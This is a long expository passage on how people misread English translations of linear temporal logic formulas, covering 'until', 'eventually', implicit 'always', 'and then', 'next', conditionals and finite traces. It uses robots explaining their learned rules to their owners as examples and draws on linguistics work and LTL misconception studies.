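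Margulis uses the term "interruption implication" for the suggestion that the first condition stops, and gives several ways to cancel it. A speaker can say that Mary played the piano "at least" until John opened the door, or add "and perhaps even afterwards". If someone asks whether Mary is still playing, you can reasonably reply that you aren't sure, but that she definitely played until John opened the door. The implication also disappears in certain longer sentences. For example, if every student who played until John opened the door will get a prize, a student who carried on playing gets one too.

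The explanation is the same as for the word "some". A person who did all the reading also did some of it, but if you say that Mary did some of the reading, listeners conclude that she didn't do all of it, because otherwise you would have said so. Likewise, anyone who played until six also played until five, but if you say only that Mary played until five, listeners conclude that she stopped then, because otherwise you would have given a later time.

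If Margulis is right, listeners should understand "until" differently depending on whether a robot describes its behaviour or its duty. Suppose it says "I will be docked until the battery is full". The stronger statement would be that it will be docked until some later time. A listener who concludes that this is false will expect the robot to leave when the battery is full, which is the exclusive reading. If the robot instead says "I *must* be docked until the battery is full", the stronger statement is that it must be docked until some later time. If that is false, the robot has no duty to stay longer but still may, as d U f allows. The misconception studies didn't test this prediction, because their formulas and lights had no equivalent of "must".

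In some sentences, the speaker can't cancel the implication that something changed. In *Liminal Until* (2018), Condoravdi and Francez give examples that involve how many times something happened. You can say that you contacted many people *before* the conference started and many more later. With "until" in place of "before", the sentence sounds contradictory, because "until" implies that the contacts fell off once the conference began. Similarly, "Hundreds died until the government intervened" implies that the intervention worked, even though it could equally have made no difference. On this account, a robot that says it answered many calls until noon would contradict itself if it added that nothing changed at noon.

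### "Not until"

The docking rule can also take a negative form, as in "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full". "Stay docked" and "don't leave the dock" are logically equivalent if the robot starts on its dock, but they work differently in English.

"Until" normally goes with a verb for something that continues, such as sleeping or being at home. It doesn't go with a verb for a single event, so "The princess arrived until midnight" is ungrammatical. But the negative version, "The princess didn't arrive until midnight", is fine, and it implies that she did arrive. *Until-phrases as obligatory free choice items* (Staniszewski, 2020) compares two sentences. After saying that Hana was home until nine, a speaker can add "I don't know if she left later". After saying that Hana didn't leave until nine, the same addition sounds wrong, because the speaker has already implied that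 she left.

A negative sentence with "until" guarantees that an event eventually happened only if the sentence denies an event rather than a state. Condoravdi (2008), in *Punctual Until as a Scalar NPI*, points out that you can say a man wasn't there until six and may not have shown up at all, because "wasn't there" denies a state. You can't say that he didn't *come* until six and may not have shown up at all, because "didn't come" denies an event.

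Karttunen's paper *Until* (1974) is the starting point for most later work on this difference. Karttunen argued that English has two words "until", one for continuing states and one for negated events. Condoravdi and Francez set out how the analysis of the second word works. Applied to the docking robot, it goes like this:

1. The sentence takes for granted that the robot leaves the dock, either when the battery is full or before that.
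2. The sentence asserts that the robot does not leave before the battery is full.
3. It follows that the robot leaves when the battery is full.

An owner who reasons this way reaches the exclusive reading without being careless. If Karttunen is right, "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" is a bad translation of d U f, because the formula lets the robot stay once the battery is full.

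Other linguists have tried to explain these sentences with a single "until". Dočekal's *Czech Dokud and Telicity* summarises de Swart's position as one word whose effects depend on how much of the sentence the negation covers. Anita Mittwoch had proposed a similar account in 1977. On her view, the princess was in a state of not having arrived, and that state lasted until midnight. For the robot, this would be a state of not leaving that lasts until the battery is full. The formula d U f expresses this, with the later departure only an implicature. If this account is right, the negative sentence matches the formula, and the owner has added the departure to it. If there are two words instead, the departure is part of what the sentence means, so the owner has understood it correctly and the formula is incomplete.

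Giannakidou's evidence that "until" is two words comes from Greek, which uses *mexri* for a state that continues up to a time. To say that the princess did not arrive until midnight, Greek speakers have to use *para monon*, literally "but only", because *mexri* is ungrammatical there. Declerck (1995), in *The Problem of Not ... Until*, takes a third view, that "not until" is a single item combining the meanings of "at" and "only", so "John didn't wake up until nine" means roughly that he woke up only at nine.

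*Lexical Ambiguity and Lexicalizations of Punctual Until* (Wright, 2024) describes how linguists were still arguing about this half a century after Karttunen's paper. However, even Staniszewski, who defends a single "until", accepts that a speaker who says "Hana didn't leave until nine" can't then deny that she left, and treats this as something any theory has to explain. In Staniszewski's theory, "until" basically means only "at some time before". In "Hana was home until nine", listeners automatically strengthen this to "throughout the time before". In "Hana didn't leave until nine", they compare the sentence with one about a longer period and conclude that she did leave in that longer period.

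Not every "not until" sentence implies that the event happened. In 1995 Hiroaki Tanaka asked subscribers to the LINGUIST List, a mailing list for linguists, which ones do. Most did, but many speakers accept "Bill didn't say another word until he died", which doesn't imply that Bill spoke after dying. Karttunen had argued that a similar sentence, that Nancy didn't get married until she died, sounds wrong because it implies a deathbed wedding. Some of Tanaka's informants accepted that one too. Laurence Horn replied with an example about the future, "Santa Claus won't get here until midnight, if then". Horn generally held that when a whole clause follows "until", as in the robot's sentence, the implication is strong but a speaker can suspend it.

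### The dock and the motor

Prasad and colleagues use two sentences about robots to show how natural the exclusive reading is. In the first, the robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, and they pair it with the reading on which the robot may stay put afterwards. The second is "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination", which they pair with the reading on which the motor then turns off.

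Most people would probably agree with this pairing. A fully charged robot still on its dock doesn't seem like a fault, but a motor still running at the destination does. In LTL, though, on U arrived works exactly like d U f. The trace {on} {on} {on, arrived} {on, arrived} … satisfies on U arrived, even though the motor never stops.

The cancellation test seems to give the opposite result. "The motor was on until the robot arrived, and in fact it is still on" is coherent, so the original sentence only suggests that the motor stopped. "The robot didn't leave the dock until its battery was full, and in fact it never left" sounds contradictory. By this test, the dock sentence should produce the exclusive reading more reliably than the motor sentence.

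Part of the explanation may be that the test uses reports of what happened, whereas the robot example is a rule. "The robot won't leave until its battery is full" can be a prediction that the robot will leave once the battery is full. It can also state a condition, that the robot must not leave with less than a full battery, and people who understand it that way needn't expect the robot to leave at all. Horn's remark that speakers can suspend the implication fits this second use.

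What listeners know about motors and docks also affects what they infer. A motor runs to get the robot somewhere, so there is no reason to keep it on after the robot arrives. A dock, however, is a good place for an idle robot. A suggestion that a speaker could take back still stands if the speaker says nothing more, as when a robot says only "my motor is on until I arrive." The cancellation test shows what a sentence commits its speaker to, but not how many listeners will draw the weaker inference anyway.

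In the slides, the correct translation of the sentence about the motor contains on U (not on and dest), where dest means that the robot is at its destination. The wrong answer meant to attract students with the exclusive misconception has on U dest instead. So Prasad and colleagues accept that "until" has the exclusive meaning in this English sentence, and the students' mistake is to think that U expresses that meaning by itself. A robot that has learned the rule on U dest might tell its owner that its motor is on until it reaches the destination. An owner who gives "until" the same exclusive meaning will wrongly conclude that the rule requires the motor to be off at the destination.

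The word "always" in that sentence can also cause trouble. In English, "always on until it arrives" means on the whole time up to the arrival. In LTL, G on means on forever, so (G on) U dest would require the motor to keep running after the robot arrived, unless the robot was at its destination from the start. People who know LTL do write such formulas. In the 2024 study, Greenman and colleagues found five answers that make sense only if the part before U applies just until the second event. For a green light that goes off and stays off, for example, two students wrote G(green) U G(not green). Greenman and colleagues admit that this formula sounds compelling when read aloud.

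### Whether the logic is at fault

On its own, the word "until" leaves unclear whether the awaited event has to happen, whether the first condition has to stop when the event happens, and whether the first condition must still hold at that moment. The formula d U f settles all three questions, but an owner who reads "stay docked until the battery is full" has to guess which of several ordinary uses of "until" applies.

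These owners arguably understand English well, and much of the fault lies with logicians for giving an ordinary word an unusual meaning. Greenman and colleagues cite what educational researchers call vernacular misconceptions, which arise when a technical term also has an everyday meaning, and they consider these especially relevant to LTL. It was fair to mark the weak reading as an error in people who had studied the operator, but it is the obvious reading for an owner who grew up with "innocent until proven guilty".

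The reply is less convincing for the exclusive reading of "stay docked until the battery is full". Staying docked is a continuing state, and a speaker can add "and perhaps even afterwards" without contradiction, so U is close to the literal meaning. The owner has made a reasonable inference that goes beyond that meaning. The reply is more convincing for "won't leave the dock until", because many linguists think this sentence does commit the robot to leaving.

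But LTL can express what the owner has in mind, since each of these readings has its own formula. Confusion arises if the program that translates the formulas uses the same word for several of them. Which reader is mistaken then depends on which formula the robot learned. If the robot had learned the weak until, d W f, an owner who thought it could wait forever on a dead charger would be right, and a logician who took "until" to mean U would have misread the rule.

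## "Eventually", an unstated "always", and the order of events

Many of the rules a robot might learn require something to happen eventually, always or next, or whenever something else happens, without using "until". Readers misunderstand these rules too, often because English speakers leave timing unstated and expect listeners to work it out, while an LTL formula has only the timing that its operators give it.

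### When the thing is already true

The formula F f requires the docking robot's battery to be full now or later. A battery that is full at the start satisfies it, even if it is never full again, as on the trace {f} { } { } …. If the robot expresses this rule as "the battery will fill up", an owner will assume that the battery starts out less than full and will reject that trace. The owner's reading, (not f) and F f, is too strong.

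Some students in the 2022 study by Greenman and colleagues read "Blue will turn on" in the same way because of the verb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* distinguishes tense, which places an event or state in time, from aspect, which concerns its internal make-up. "Will be on" and "will turn on" have the same tense, but the first describes a state and the second a change. A program that translates F on is given only the statement "on", so if it writes "turn on" to sound more natural, it adds a change that isn't in the formula. LTL can express the change as F ((not on) and X on), which requires the light to be off at some moment and on at the next.

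Readers can misunderstand verbs of change even in English that experts designed to be exact. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested a requirements language based on Konrad and Cheng's structured English. Their participants, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, read English sentences with a fixed formal meaning and judged whether timing diagrams complied with them, which is close to what a robot's owner does. The 26 people with no training in the language were right 75% of the time, and the ten with some training 79%.

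Five of the 17 sentence patterns contained the phrase "once R becomes satisfied", which is meant to cover every change of R from false to true. Henkel and colleagues suspected that readers might also count an R that is true from the start, or think that "once" covers only the first change. Four of these five patterns had a diagram that only 11% to 17% of participants judged correctly. For the other 12 patterns, at least 39% of participants judged each diagram correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so most participants must have misread those four sentences in the same way.

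### The first time or any time

Another misreading of "eventually" is that it refers to the first time something happens. Greenman and colleagues asked people to write a formula for a red light that is on in exactly one state. Several wrote:

F (red and X G (not red))

This formula requires a moment when the light is on and after which it is never on again. The trace {red} { } {red} { } … satisfies it because position 2 is such a moment, although the light is on twice. The formula would be right if F picked out the first red moment. Greenman and colleagues call this an "eager" F, and they found it in four of the researchers' answers and in those of 15 students. They had also seen it in a robotics paper and in research talks. A correct formula is (not red) U (red and X G (not red)), which keeps the light off until the only moment it is on.

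In their 2024 study, Greenman and colleagues named the error "implicit prefix" because the formula describes the end of the trace correctly but leaves the beginning unconstrained. They found 24 such answers to a similar question. Only 14 people gave them, since three of the groups took a test that asked for each formula twice, once for infinite traces and once for traces that end. Eight of the answers came from the symposium attendees and their colleagues.

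Four students in the 2022 study made the same mistake when judging traces rather than writing formulas. The formula was "eventually (always Red)", which requires the light to be on permanently from some moment onwards. The students thought the permanent stretch had to begin the first time the light came on, so they would reject {red} { } {red} {red} …, which satisfies the formula. An owner who hears that the robot will "eventually stay docked for good" might also read the rule too strongly and object if the robot docks, leaves and then docks permanently.

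Prasad and colleagues describe the misconception as expecting F x to behave like (not x) U x. But the two formulas are equivalent, because if x is ever true, there is a first moment when it is. The eager reading changes the meaning only if the formula adds a condition on that moment, as "and X G (not red)" does. A robot can safely say that it will eventually dock, but people could misread "it will eventually dock and never leave again" as referring to the first time it docks.

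### An "always" that the formula lacks

A formula without a temporal operator in front applies only at the start of the trace. For example, "if red then X X X red" means that if the light is on at position 0, it is on at position 3. The trace { } {red} { } { } … satisfies it, because the light is off at position 0. Many people read the formula as a general rule, as if it began with G, and the trace violates that rule.

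Greenman and colleagues used the label "implicit G" for answers that wrongly added or left out an "always", and "implicit F" for the same errors with "eventually". The table shows how many they found in each kind of task.

| Group | G: judging traces | G: describing formulas | G: writing formulas | F: judging traces | F: describing formulas | F: writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: 57 logic students | 3 | 13 | 47 | 12 | 5 | 10 |
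| 2022: 29 researchers | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022: 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2024: 22 students of self-programming agents | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 2024: 18 students, same course a year later | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| 2024: 24 symposium attendees and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 2024: 31 embedded-systems students, before the lecture | 13 | 1 | 23 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
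| 2024: 24 embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 1 | 7 | 23 | 11 | 1 | 4 |

People made most of the errors with G when writing formulas, and in the 2022 study the usual mistake was to leave G out. When people described formulas in English, they more often added an "always" that wasn't in the formula. The formula about position 3 accounts for 16 of the 22 errors with G in the 2022 descriptions. Four of those 16 came from researchers, and only about 17 researchers would have seen the question.

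Readers can also mistakenly add an "eventually" to a formula with no operator in front. One trace question had the formula "Red" by itself, which requires the red light to be on at position 0. Greenman and colleagues say formulas like this cause trouble, and 14 of the students' trace answers in their study showed a mistaken "eventually". They wondered whether some students thought they could skip the start of a trace, but heard no sign of this from those who thought aloud.

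A robot could well learn a rule that lacks G. If the battery was low at the start of every demonstration, "if low then X d" fits the examples as well as "G (if low then X d)" does, and a program designed to favor short formulas will return the shorter one. The robot might then tell its owner, "If the battery is low, I dock at the next moment." The owner will expect this whenever the battery is low, but the rule applies only at the start. On the trace { } {low} {low} {low} …, the battery runs low and the robot never docks, but the trace still satisfies the rule.

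The opposite mistake is possible because many English sentences can describe either a habit or a single occasion. Gordon (2025), in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, gives the example "The door will open when you approach". It could mean that the door opens whenever somebody approaches, which linguists call a habitual reading, or that it will open on one particular occasion. Following Renaat Declerck, Gordon explains that the ambiguity arises because the same sentence can describe each instance of a habit and the habit as a whole.

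Suppose the robot's rule does have a G, and the robot says "I will dock when my battery is low". An owner who takes this as a remark about today will accept {low} {d} {low} { } …, in which the robot docks the first time its battery is low but not the second. This reading is too weak, and it is a particular risk when the robot is justifying an action, because someone who asks "why did you do that?" has a single occasion in mind.

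People rarely misunderstand a simple sentence that states "always". In the study by Henkel and colleagues, 99% of judgments about "it is always the case that R holds" were correct. All 17 sentence patterns in the study begin with "it is always the case that", so the results don't show what readers assume when the phrase is missing.

Readers can also add an "always" inside a rule. The most common misconception in the LTL Tutor's data, linked to 29% of wrong answers, was expecting a G that isn't there. Prasad and colleagues give the example of reading G (if x then y) as G (if x then G y), which requires y to hold forever once x has happened. The trace {x, y} { } { } … satisfies the first formula but not the second.

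The requirements language has a similar problem with the verb "holds". "R holds after at most 2 seconds" means that R is permanently true from then on. But in "if R holds, then S holds after at most 2 seconds", S only has to be true for a while. Henkel and colleagues noticed this inconsistency while preparing their study, attributed it to an oversight and left it in to see how people would interpret it. Participants judged 71% of diagrams correctly for the first pattern and 76% for the second.

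### "And" as "and then"

In logic, "x and y" is equivalent to "y and x", but the English sentence "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset" describes two events in order. Gordon, who gives this example, treats the order as an implicature because a speaker can cancel it. "I got on my horse, and earlier I rode into the sunset" is odd but not contradictory, so "and" can't itself mean "and then".

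The same thing happens without "and". If somebody says "I wrote a specification. I ran a checker. I fixed some bugs", listeners assume that the events happened in that order. Linguists describe this as narrative time, in which each new clause in a story describes a later event unless something indicates otherwise. The philosopher Paul Grice attributed the effect to a general rule of conversation, "Be orderly", under which speakers recount events in the order they happened.

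Wilson and Sperber (1998), in *Pragmatics and time*, accept that listeners infer the order of events but dispute Grice's view that this order is not part of what the speaker strictly says. In one of their examples, somebody complains that at every party either they get drunk and people ignore them, or people ignore them and they get drunk. If "and" conveyed no order, the two halves would be equivalent and the sentence would be pointless. It isn't, so they conclude that the inferred order is part of what the speaker asserts. If they are right, an owner who takes a robot's "and" as "and then" has understood the English correctly, and the fault is in the rendering.

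Wilson and Sperber also show that "Be orderly" is too simple. When the home crowd cheers and the away crowd boos, both happen at once. A man who drinks half a bottle of whisky and writes a letter may do them in either order, or together. They argue that listeners work out the order from what they know about the events. So a program can't predict from the word "and" alone what order an owner will infer.

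Suppose the robot has the rule F (d and c), where c means "the door is closed", and expresses it as "I must dock and close the door". The formula requires a moment when the robot is docked and the door is closed. The owner is likely to expect the robot to dock first and then close the door. On the trace {c} {c, d} { } …, the door is already closed when the robot docks, which satisfies the formula but not the owner's expectation. On {d} {c} { } …, the robot docks before the door is closed, as the owner expects, but it has left the dock by the time the door is closed, which violates the formula.

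People who translate English into formulas sometimes treat "and" as setting an order. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) pairs "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" with F (red_room and F green_room), which requires a visit to the green room no earlier than a visit to the red one. A robot with the rule (F red_room) and (F green_room) could visit the rooms in either order. If it describes its rule as visiting the red room and the green room, its owner can't tell which formula it follows. The formulas differ on the trace {green_room} {red_room} { } …, which satisfies only the one without an order.

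### "Next" and counting moments

The formula X X X on means that the light is on at position 3, whatever happens at positions 1 and 2. The trace { } { } { } {on} { } … satisfies it, but beginners who think X covers several moments would reject that trace.

Greenman and colleagues found 23 answers of this kind in their 2024 study, all from the embedded-systems students: six when judging traces, four when describing formulas and 13 when writing them. After a "not", the same belief makes a reading too weak instead of too strong. Eleven of the written answers used G (not X X X red) for the sentence "Red cannot stay on for 3 states in a row". That formula actually forbids the light from being on at any moment from position 3 onwards. A light that forever alternates between on and off violates the formula but satisfies the English sentence.

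People with more training also lost track of which moment X refers to. In the 2022 study, 16 descriptions, two of them by researchers, gave the wrong moment for a statement preceded by X. A robot's owner also doesn't know how long a moment is. "At the next moment" could mean within a millisecond or after the robot has finished its current task.

### Gordon's reanalysis

Gordon tries to explain mistakes from the 2022 study by the way English conveys time. The paper covers the 15 wrong formulas that researchers wrote and the 25 that the students who thought aloud wrote. All were translations of the same five English sentences, which Greenman and colleagues had already reworded to remove ambiguities. Gordon judged that an implicature, or a confusion between a habit and a single occasion, could account for at least part of the error in 12 of the researchers' 15 formulas and 12 of the students'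 25. The table shows the labels, and a mistake could have more than one.

| Possible explanation | Researchers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Habit or single occasion | 8 | 10 |
| "And" as "and then" | 3 | 0 |
| "If … then" as "if … then next" | 0 | 2 |
| Narrative time | 2 | 0 |

One researcher, for example, wrote (not red) U (red and G (not red)) to mean that the light is on exactly once. No trace satisfies this formula, because it requires the light to be on and off at the same moment. The formula would be correct if "and" meant "and at the next moment", as it often does in English.

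Another researcher was translating a sentence which requires that, whenever the red light is on, it goes off at the next moment and is back on one moment later. The answer was:

if F red then X ((not red) and X red)

Here X refers to position 1, regardless of when the light comes on. In a story, though, mentioning that the light comes on would take the listener to that moment, and they would count "next" from there. The formula also lacks a G, so Gordon gave it two labels.

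Gordon did all the labelling alone, so agreement between labellers could not be measured. He started without a fixed list of explanations and reviewed the labels several weeks later. The paper acknowledges that some of the mistakes could be random slips, and that nobody recorded how many participants were native English speakers. The printed table counts four relevant mistakes by researchers on the fifth sentence but gives only two labels for them. If only the labelled mistakes count, the researchers' total is ten of 15.

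A more basic limitation is that 17 of the 18 "habit" labels are on mistakes that Greenman and colleagues had already classified as implicit G. The reanalysis explains these missing operators linguistically, but a participant who forgot to write G would have produced the same formula. There are only seven labels for "and", "if" and narrative time, but they are more informative, because a slip is less likely to produce a formula that would be right if the clock moved forward.

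### From writers to readers

Gordon's participants turned English into formulas, whereas a robot's owner reads English that a program has made from a formula. In 23 of the 24 mistakes, the participant left something out of the formula that the English conveyed. These participants may have understood the sentence and assumed that the formula would convey the same things, so their mistakes don't show that anybody misreads "whenever".

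They do suggest what will happen in the other direction, when a program translates formulas into English. The program translates only what is in the formula. If it produces "if the light is on, it is on three moments later", the formula has no "always", but a reader used to ordinary English will probably supply one. The habits that make writers leave out operators would then make readers add them. The 16 people who added an "always" when describing the formula about position 3 are some evidence for this, although they were reading a formula and not an English sentence.

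An owner who hears a fluent sentence has little reason to interpret it differently because a program produced it, and even less as the program's English improves. But implicatures depend on the listener assuming that the speaker chose their words with care, and people may not assume this of a machine. None of these studies tested whether they do.

### How people read "if"

*How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* reports a survey that Jannik Fischbach and colleagues ran in 2021 on how people read English conditionals. Most of the 104 respondents worked in Germany, and 94% were not native English speakers. Each read 12 conditional sentences: four about an automatic car door, four from aerospace documents, and four that repeated the door sentences with abstract names such as "event A". Each set had one sentence with "if", one with "when", one with "while" and one with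 "after".

A few short traces are enough to distinguish the three readings of timing that respondents could choose from:

| Reading | Formula | {p, q} { } … | {p} {q} { } … | {p} { } {q} { } … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | G (if p then q) | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Immediately afterwards | G (if p then X q) | violated | satisfied | violated |
| At some point | G (if p then F q) | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

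The survey matched F with the answer "at some indefinite point after". But F also includes the present, so people who chose that answer may have had in mind the stricter formula G (if p then X F q), which the first trace violates.

The conjunction strongly affected how respondents understood the timing. They largely agreed that "while" means at the same time. Almost nobody read "after" that way, but respondents were split between "immediately afterwards" and "at some point". They disagreed most about "if" and "when". For one sentence, 34 chose "at the same time", 43 "immediately afterwards" and 19 "at some point". This supports the shopping robot's use of "while" for conditions that must hold at the same time, and suggests that "if" and "when" don't convey timing well on their own.

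People's answers also depended on what they knew about the subject. For the door, 33% of answers were "at the same time" and 31% were "immediately afterwards". The abstract sentences had the same grammar, but "at some point" rose to 47%, and fewer than 19% of answers can have been "immediately afterwards". Presumably people expect a car door to respond at once but have no such expectation about event A. An owner's reading of "if the battery is low, I dock" will likewise depend on how urgent they think a low battery is.

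The survey also asked what happens if the first part never occurs. In 51% of answers, respondents said the sentence doesn't specify, which is how logic treats "if". In 47%, they said the second part doesn't occur either, reading "if" as "if and only if". Answers were divided even about the car door, a system respondents knew. Fischbach and colleagues recommend that requirements always state what happens when the first part doesn't occur.

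The rule G (if low then F d) allows the trace { } {d} { } …, in which the robot docks although its battery is never low. An owner who reads "if" as "only if" will think the robot has broken its rule. That reading is too strong, and docking without a low battery is ordinary, since a robot may have many reasons to dock.

To express the stricter reading in LTL, Fischbach and colleagues add G (if not p then not F q), which forbids more than they intended. On the trace {p} {q} { } …, q follows p immediately, but the added formula fails at position 1, where p is false and q is true. Combined with G (if p then X q), it can be satisfied only if p is true at every position or at none. This doesn't affect the survey results, because respondents answered in words. The weak-until formula (not q) W p comes closer, because it forbids q from happening before p has happened.

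### Leaving out "eventually"

The shopping robot's program drops "eventually" from its sentences. That is reasonable for reports of past events, such as "I bought the glasses", which means the robot bought them at some moment. It also works for bans on actions, such as the rule against shoplifting, which still sounds like a general prohibition.

Positive rules are riskier because rules with "must" often describe habits, like "I must leave the house with my keys". "I must leave the store while holding everything" comes from a formula with F, which requires something to happen at least once for each object. A reader could instead take the sentence to mean that whenever the robot leaves, it must be holding everything. A robot that leaves with both objects, returns and later leaves empty-handed satisfies the formula but breaks the rule as this reader understands it.

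Conversely, a robot that never leaves the store violates the formula but can't break a rule about how to leave. In the published scenario, where the robot has money for only one object, a user with the habitual reading might conclude that it ought to stay in the store forever. "I must eventually leave the store while holding everything" would largely prevent this misreading, because "eventually" makes clear that leaving is required.

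Leaving out "eventually" is worse when the rule describes a state instead of an action. F d would become "I must be docked", which most people would read as a duty to be docked now, or all the time. The trace { } {d} { } … satisfies F d but neither of those readings. "I must dock" is better because docking is an action the robot can complete once, although it also suggests the robot isn't on the dock yet.

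The program can't express conditional rules because it handles only one temporal operator at a time, but an extended version would have to express G (if low then F d). Without "eventually", this becomes "if my battery is low, I must dock", and the survey suggests that readers would disagree about whether the robot has to dock at once. An owner who thinks it does will accuse the robot of breaking its rule if it finishes cleaning first. Keeping "eventually" would make clear that the robot may delay, though some owners might then wonder why a robot that docks immediately didn't wait.

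## Rules about episodes that end

A docking robot's rules may apply only to a single shift, from when its owner starts it in the morning until they switch it off at night. LTLf, the variant of LTL for traces that end, suits such rules. Its formulas look the same as LTL formulas, so a translation program will produce the same English for both, but some formulas mean something quite different in LTLf.

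From here on, a trace printed without dots at the end stops at its last state.

### Truth conditions on a finite trace

De Giacomo and Vardi define G, F and U on a finite trace in the usual way, but restrict them to positions up to the last one, n. X x is true at position i if i is less than n and x is true at position i + 1, so X x is false at n whatever x is. This means that "not X x" and "X not x", which are equivalent on infinite traces, differ at the last position of a finite trace, where "not X x" is true and "X not x" is false.

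Logicians therefore add a second operator, the weak next, which can be written Xw. The formula Xw x is true at position i if x is true at position i + 1 or if i is the last position. The ordinary X is then called the strong next. In their slides for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) paraphrase X as "next state, which must exist" and Xw as "next state, if it exists".

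Suppose the robot has to be docked one moment after its battery runs low. On the trace {d} { } {low}, the battery runs low just as the shift ends. This trace satisfies G (if low then Xw d) but violates G (if low then X d), even though "whenever my battery is low, I am docked at the next moment" is a natural translation of both. Using X instead of Xw can even make a rule impossible to satisfy. On infinite traces, G X d is an ordinary rule that requires the robot to be docked at every moment after the first, but no finite trace satisfies it, because the last state would need a successor.

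### "Always a point in the future"

The formulas G F x and F G x have different meanings on infinite traces. If d means "the robot is docked", a robot that docks every night and leaves every morning, forever, satisfies G F d but not F G d, which requires it to eventually stay docked forever. On a finite trace, both formulas mean only that x is true in the last state.

On a trace whose last position is n, G F x is true exactly when x is true at n. If G F x is true, then F x is true at every position, including n. No position comes after n, so x must be true at n itself. Conversely, if x is true at n, then F x is true at every position, because n is either that position or a later one, and so G F x is true.

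F G x requires some position from which x stays true through n, so x is true at n. Conversely, if x is true at n, then n is such a position, since "from n through n" covers only one state. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that applying "always" directly to "eventually", or the reverse, achieves nothing useful in LTLf.

The pattern table in the LTL Tutor by Prasad and colleagues translates G F x as "There will always be a point in the future where x holds". That is a good translation for infinite traces, which the Tutor teaches. But if a robot used it for a rule about a single shift and told its owner, "There will always be a point in the future where I am docked," the owner would probably expect the robot to keep returning to its dock during the day.

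| Shift | Formula G F d | Owner who expects regular returns |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out all day, docks at the last moment: { } { } { } { } {d} | satisfied | rejects |
| Returns regularly, is out when the shift ends: {d} { } {d} { } | violated | accepts |
| Returns regularly, is docked when the shift ends: { } {d} { } {d} | satisfied | accepts |

An owner who reads the rule this way would wrongly reject the first trace and wrongly accept the second. Taking "in the future" to mean strictly later than now is worse, because the last moment of a shift has no later moment, so no shift could comply. De Giacomo and Vardi's English has this flaw. They describe G F x as requiring "a point later in the trace" for every point, and then correctly reduce it to a condition on the last point.

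F G x misleads in a different way. The Tutor's sentence for F G (not a) is "Eventually, it will never be the case that a holds". If a means that the robot is in the bedroom, an owner would expect it to leave the bedroom at some point and stay out for good. On a finite trace, the robot satisfies the rule even if it stays in the bedroom until the end of the shift and leaves only at the last moment. It can also go back as soon as the next shift starts, because the rule covers only one shift.

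The two operators remain useful together if a condition comes between them. G (if low then F d) still requires the robot to dock, at that moment or later in the shift, whenever its battery is low. But even rules of this kind can conflict on finite traces when they would not on infinite ones. Consider a robot that patrols a house under four rules:

- It must visit the kitchen at some point.
- Whenever it is in the kitchen, it must be in the hall then or later.
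- Whenever it is in the hall, it must be in the kitchen then or later.
- It can never be in both at once.

A robot that runs forever can satisfy all four rules by going back and forth between the two rooms. In a shift that ends, there must be a last moment when the robot is in one of the rooms, and the rules then require a later visit to the other room, which it will never make. An owner could understand each rule separately and not notice that the robot must break one of them. The four formulas are an example from *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, with the rooms added here.

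### Rules that are the same either way

In a 2014 paper, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali asked which formulas avoid such surprises. They extend each finite trace forever with states in which a special statement, "end", is true and every other statement is false. A formula is insensitive to infiniteness if, for every finite trace, it is true of the original trace exactly when it is true of the extended one.

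The docking rule d U f passes this test. The battery is never full after the end, so it has to be full before then on both the finite trace and the continued one. The weak until, d W f, fails. If a robot waits on a dead charger for its whole shift, d W f is true on the finite trace. It is false on the continued trace, because d becomes false at the end and the battery was never full. G d, G F d and F G d fail for the same reason.

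Declare is a system for describing business processes by rules. Its 18 rule patterns are inspired by the catalogue that Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett compiled for infinite traces. De Giacomo and colleagues applied the test to these patterns and report that 17 are insensitive. The exception is meant to prevent task b from coming immediately after task a, which by their explanation amounts to G (if a then X (not b)). (They print "if and only if" instead of "if", but that would also force b to follow every task other than a.) On a finite trace, this rule also prevents a from being the last task, because X requires a next state. They point out that the informal description repeated across the papers on Declare does not mention this. Replacing X with Xw solves the problem.

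At least one other pattern seems to have the same fault, although the paper lists it as insensitive. The pattern is supposed to require an a before every b, with no other b in between. The trace {a} {b} complies with this, but the printed formula includes G (if b then X ((not b) W a)), which is false here because nothing follows b. Errors of this kind are evidently easy to make, even for people looking for them.

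A computer can check whether a formula is insensitive, and *Do You Need Infinite Time?* (2019) establishes further conditions under which the distinction between finite and infinite traces disappears. A robot could use such checks to identify which of its rules it can describe with sentences designed for infinite traces. The end of the trace can still matter for a rule that passes. F d passes only because the continued trace contains no docking after the end, so an owner who hears "I will eventually dock" and thinks that docking tomorrow would count has misread a rule about today's shift.

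### What students and experts got wrong

In their 2024 study of misconceptions, Greenman and colleagues tested understanding of LTLf in two groups of students and one group of symposium attendees and their colleagues. They found two kinds of error that can't occur with infinite traces alone. A "length" error is an answer that requires too many or too few states. A "last" error is an attempt to describe the final state of a trace that has none.

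| Error | 22 students (2023) | 18 students (2024) | 24 symposium attendees and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, judging traces | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Length, describing formulas | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Length, writing formulas | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Last, writing formulas | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The students made 24 length errors and the symposium group made eight, but the symposium group's test was much shorter. Each person judged three traces instead of six, described two formulas instead of four, and wrote two instead of five. On the full test, the group might well have made about twice as many errors.

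All 11 errors in describing formulas came from two questions. One asked about this formula:

red and not X blue

Four people, one of them from the symposium group, described it as requiring red in the first state and no blue in the second. This implies that there is a second state, but the one-state trace {red} also satisfies the formula, because "not X blue" is true when nothing comes next. This overly strong reading is hard to avoid in ordinary English. "The light is not blue at the next moment" also sounds as if there will be a next moment.

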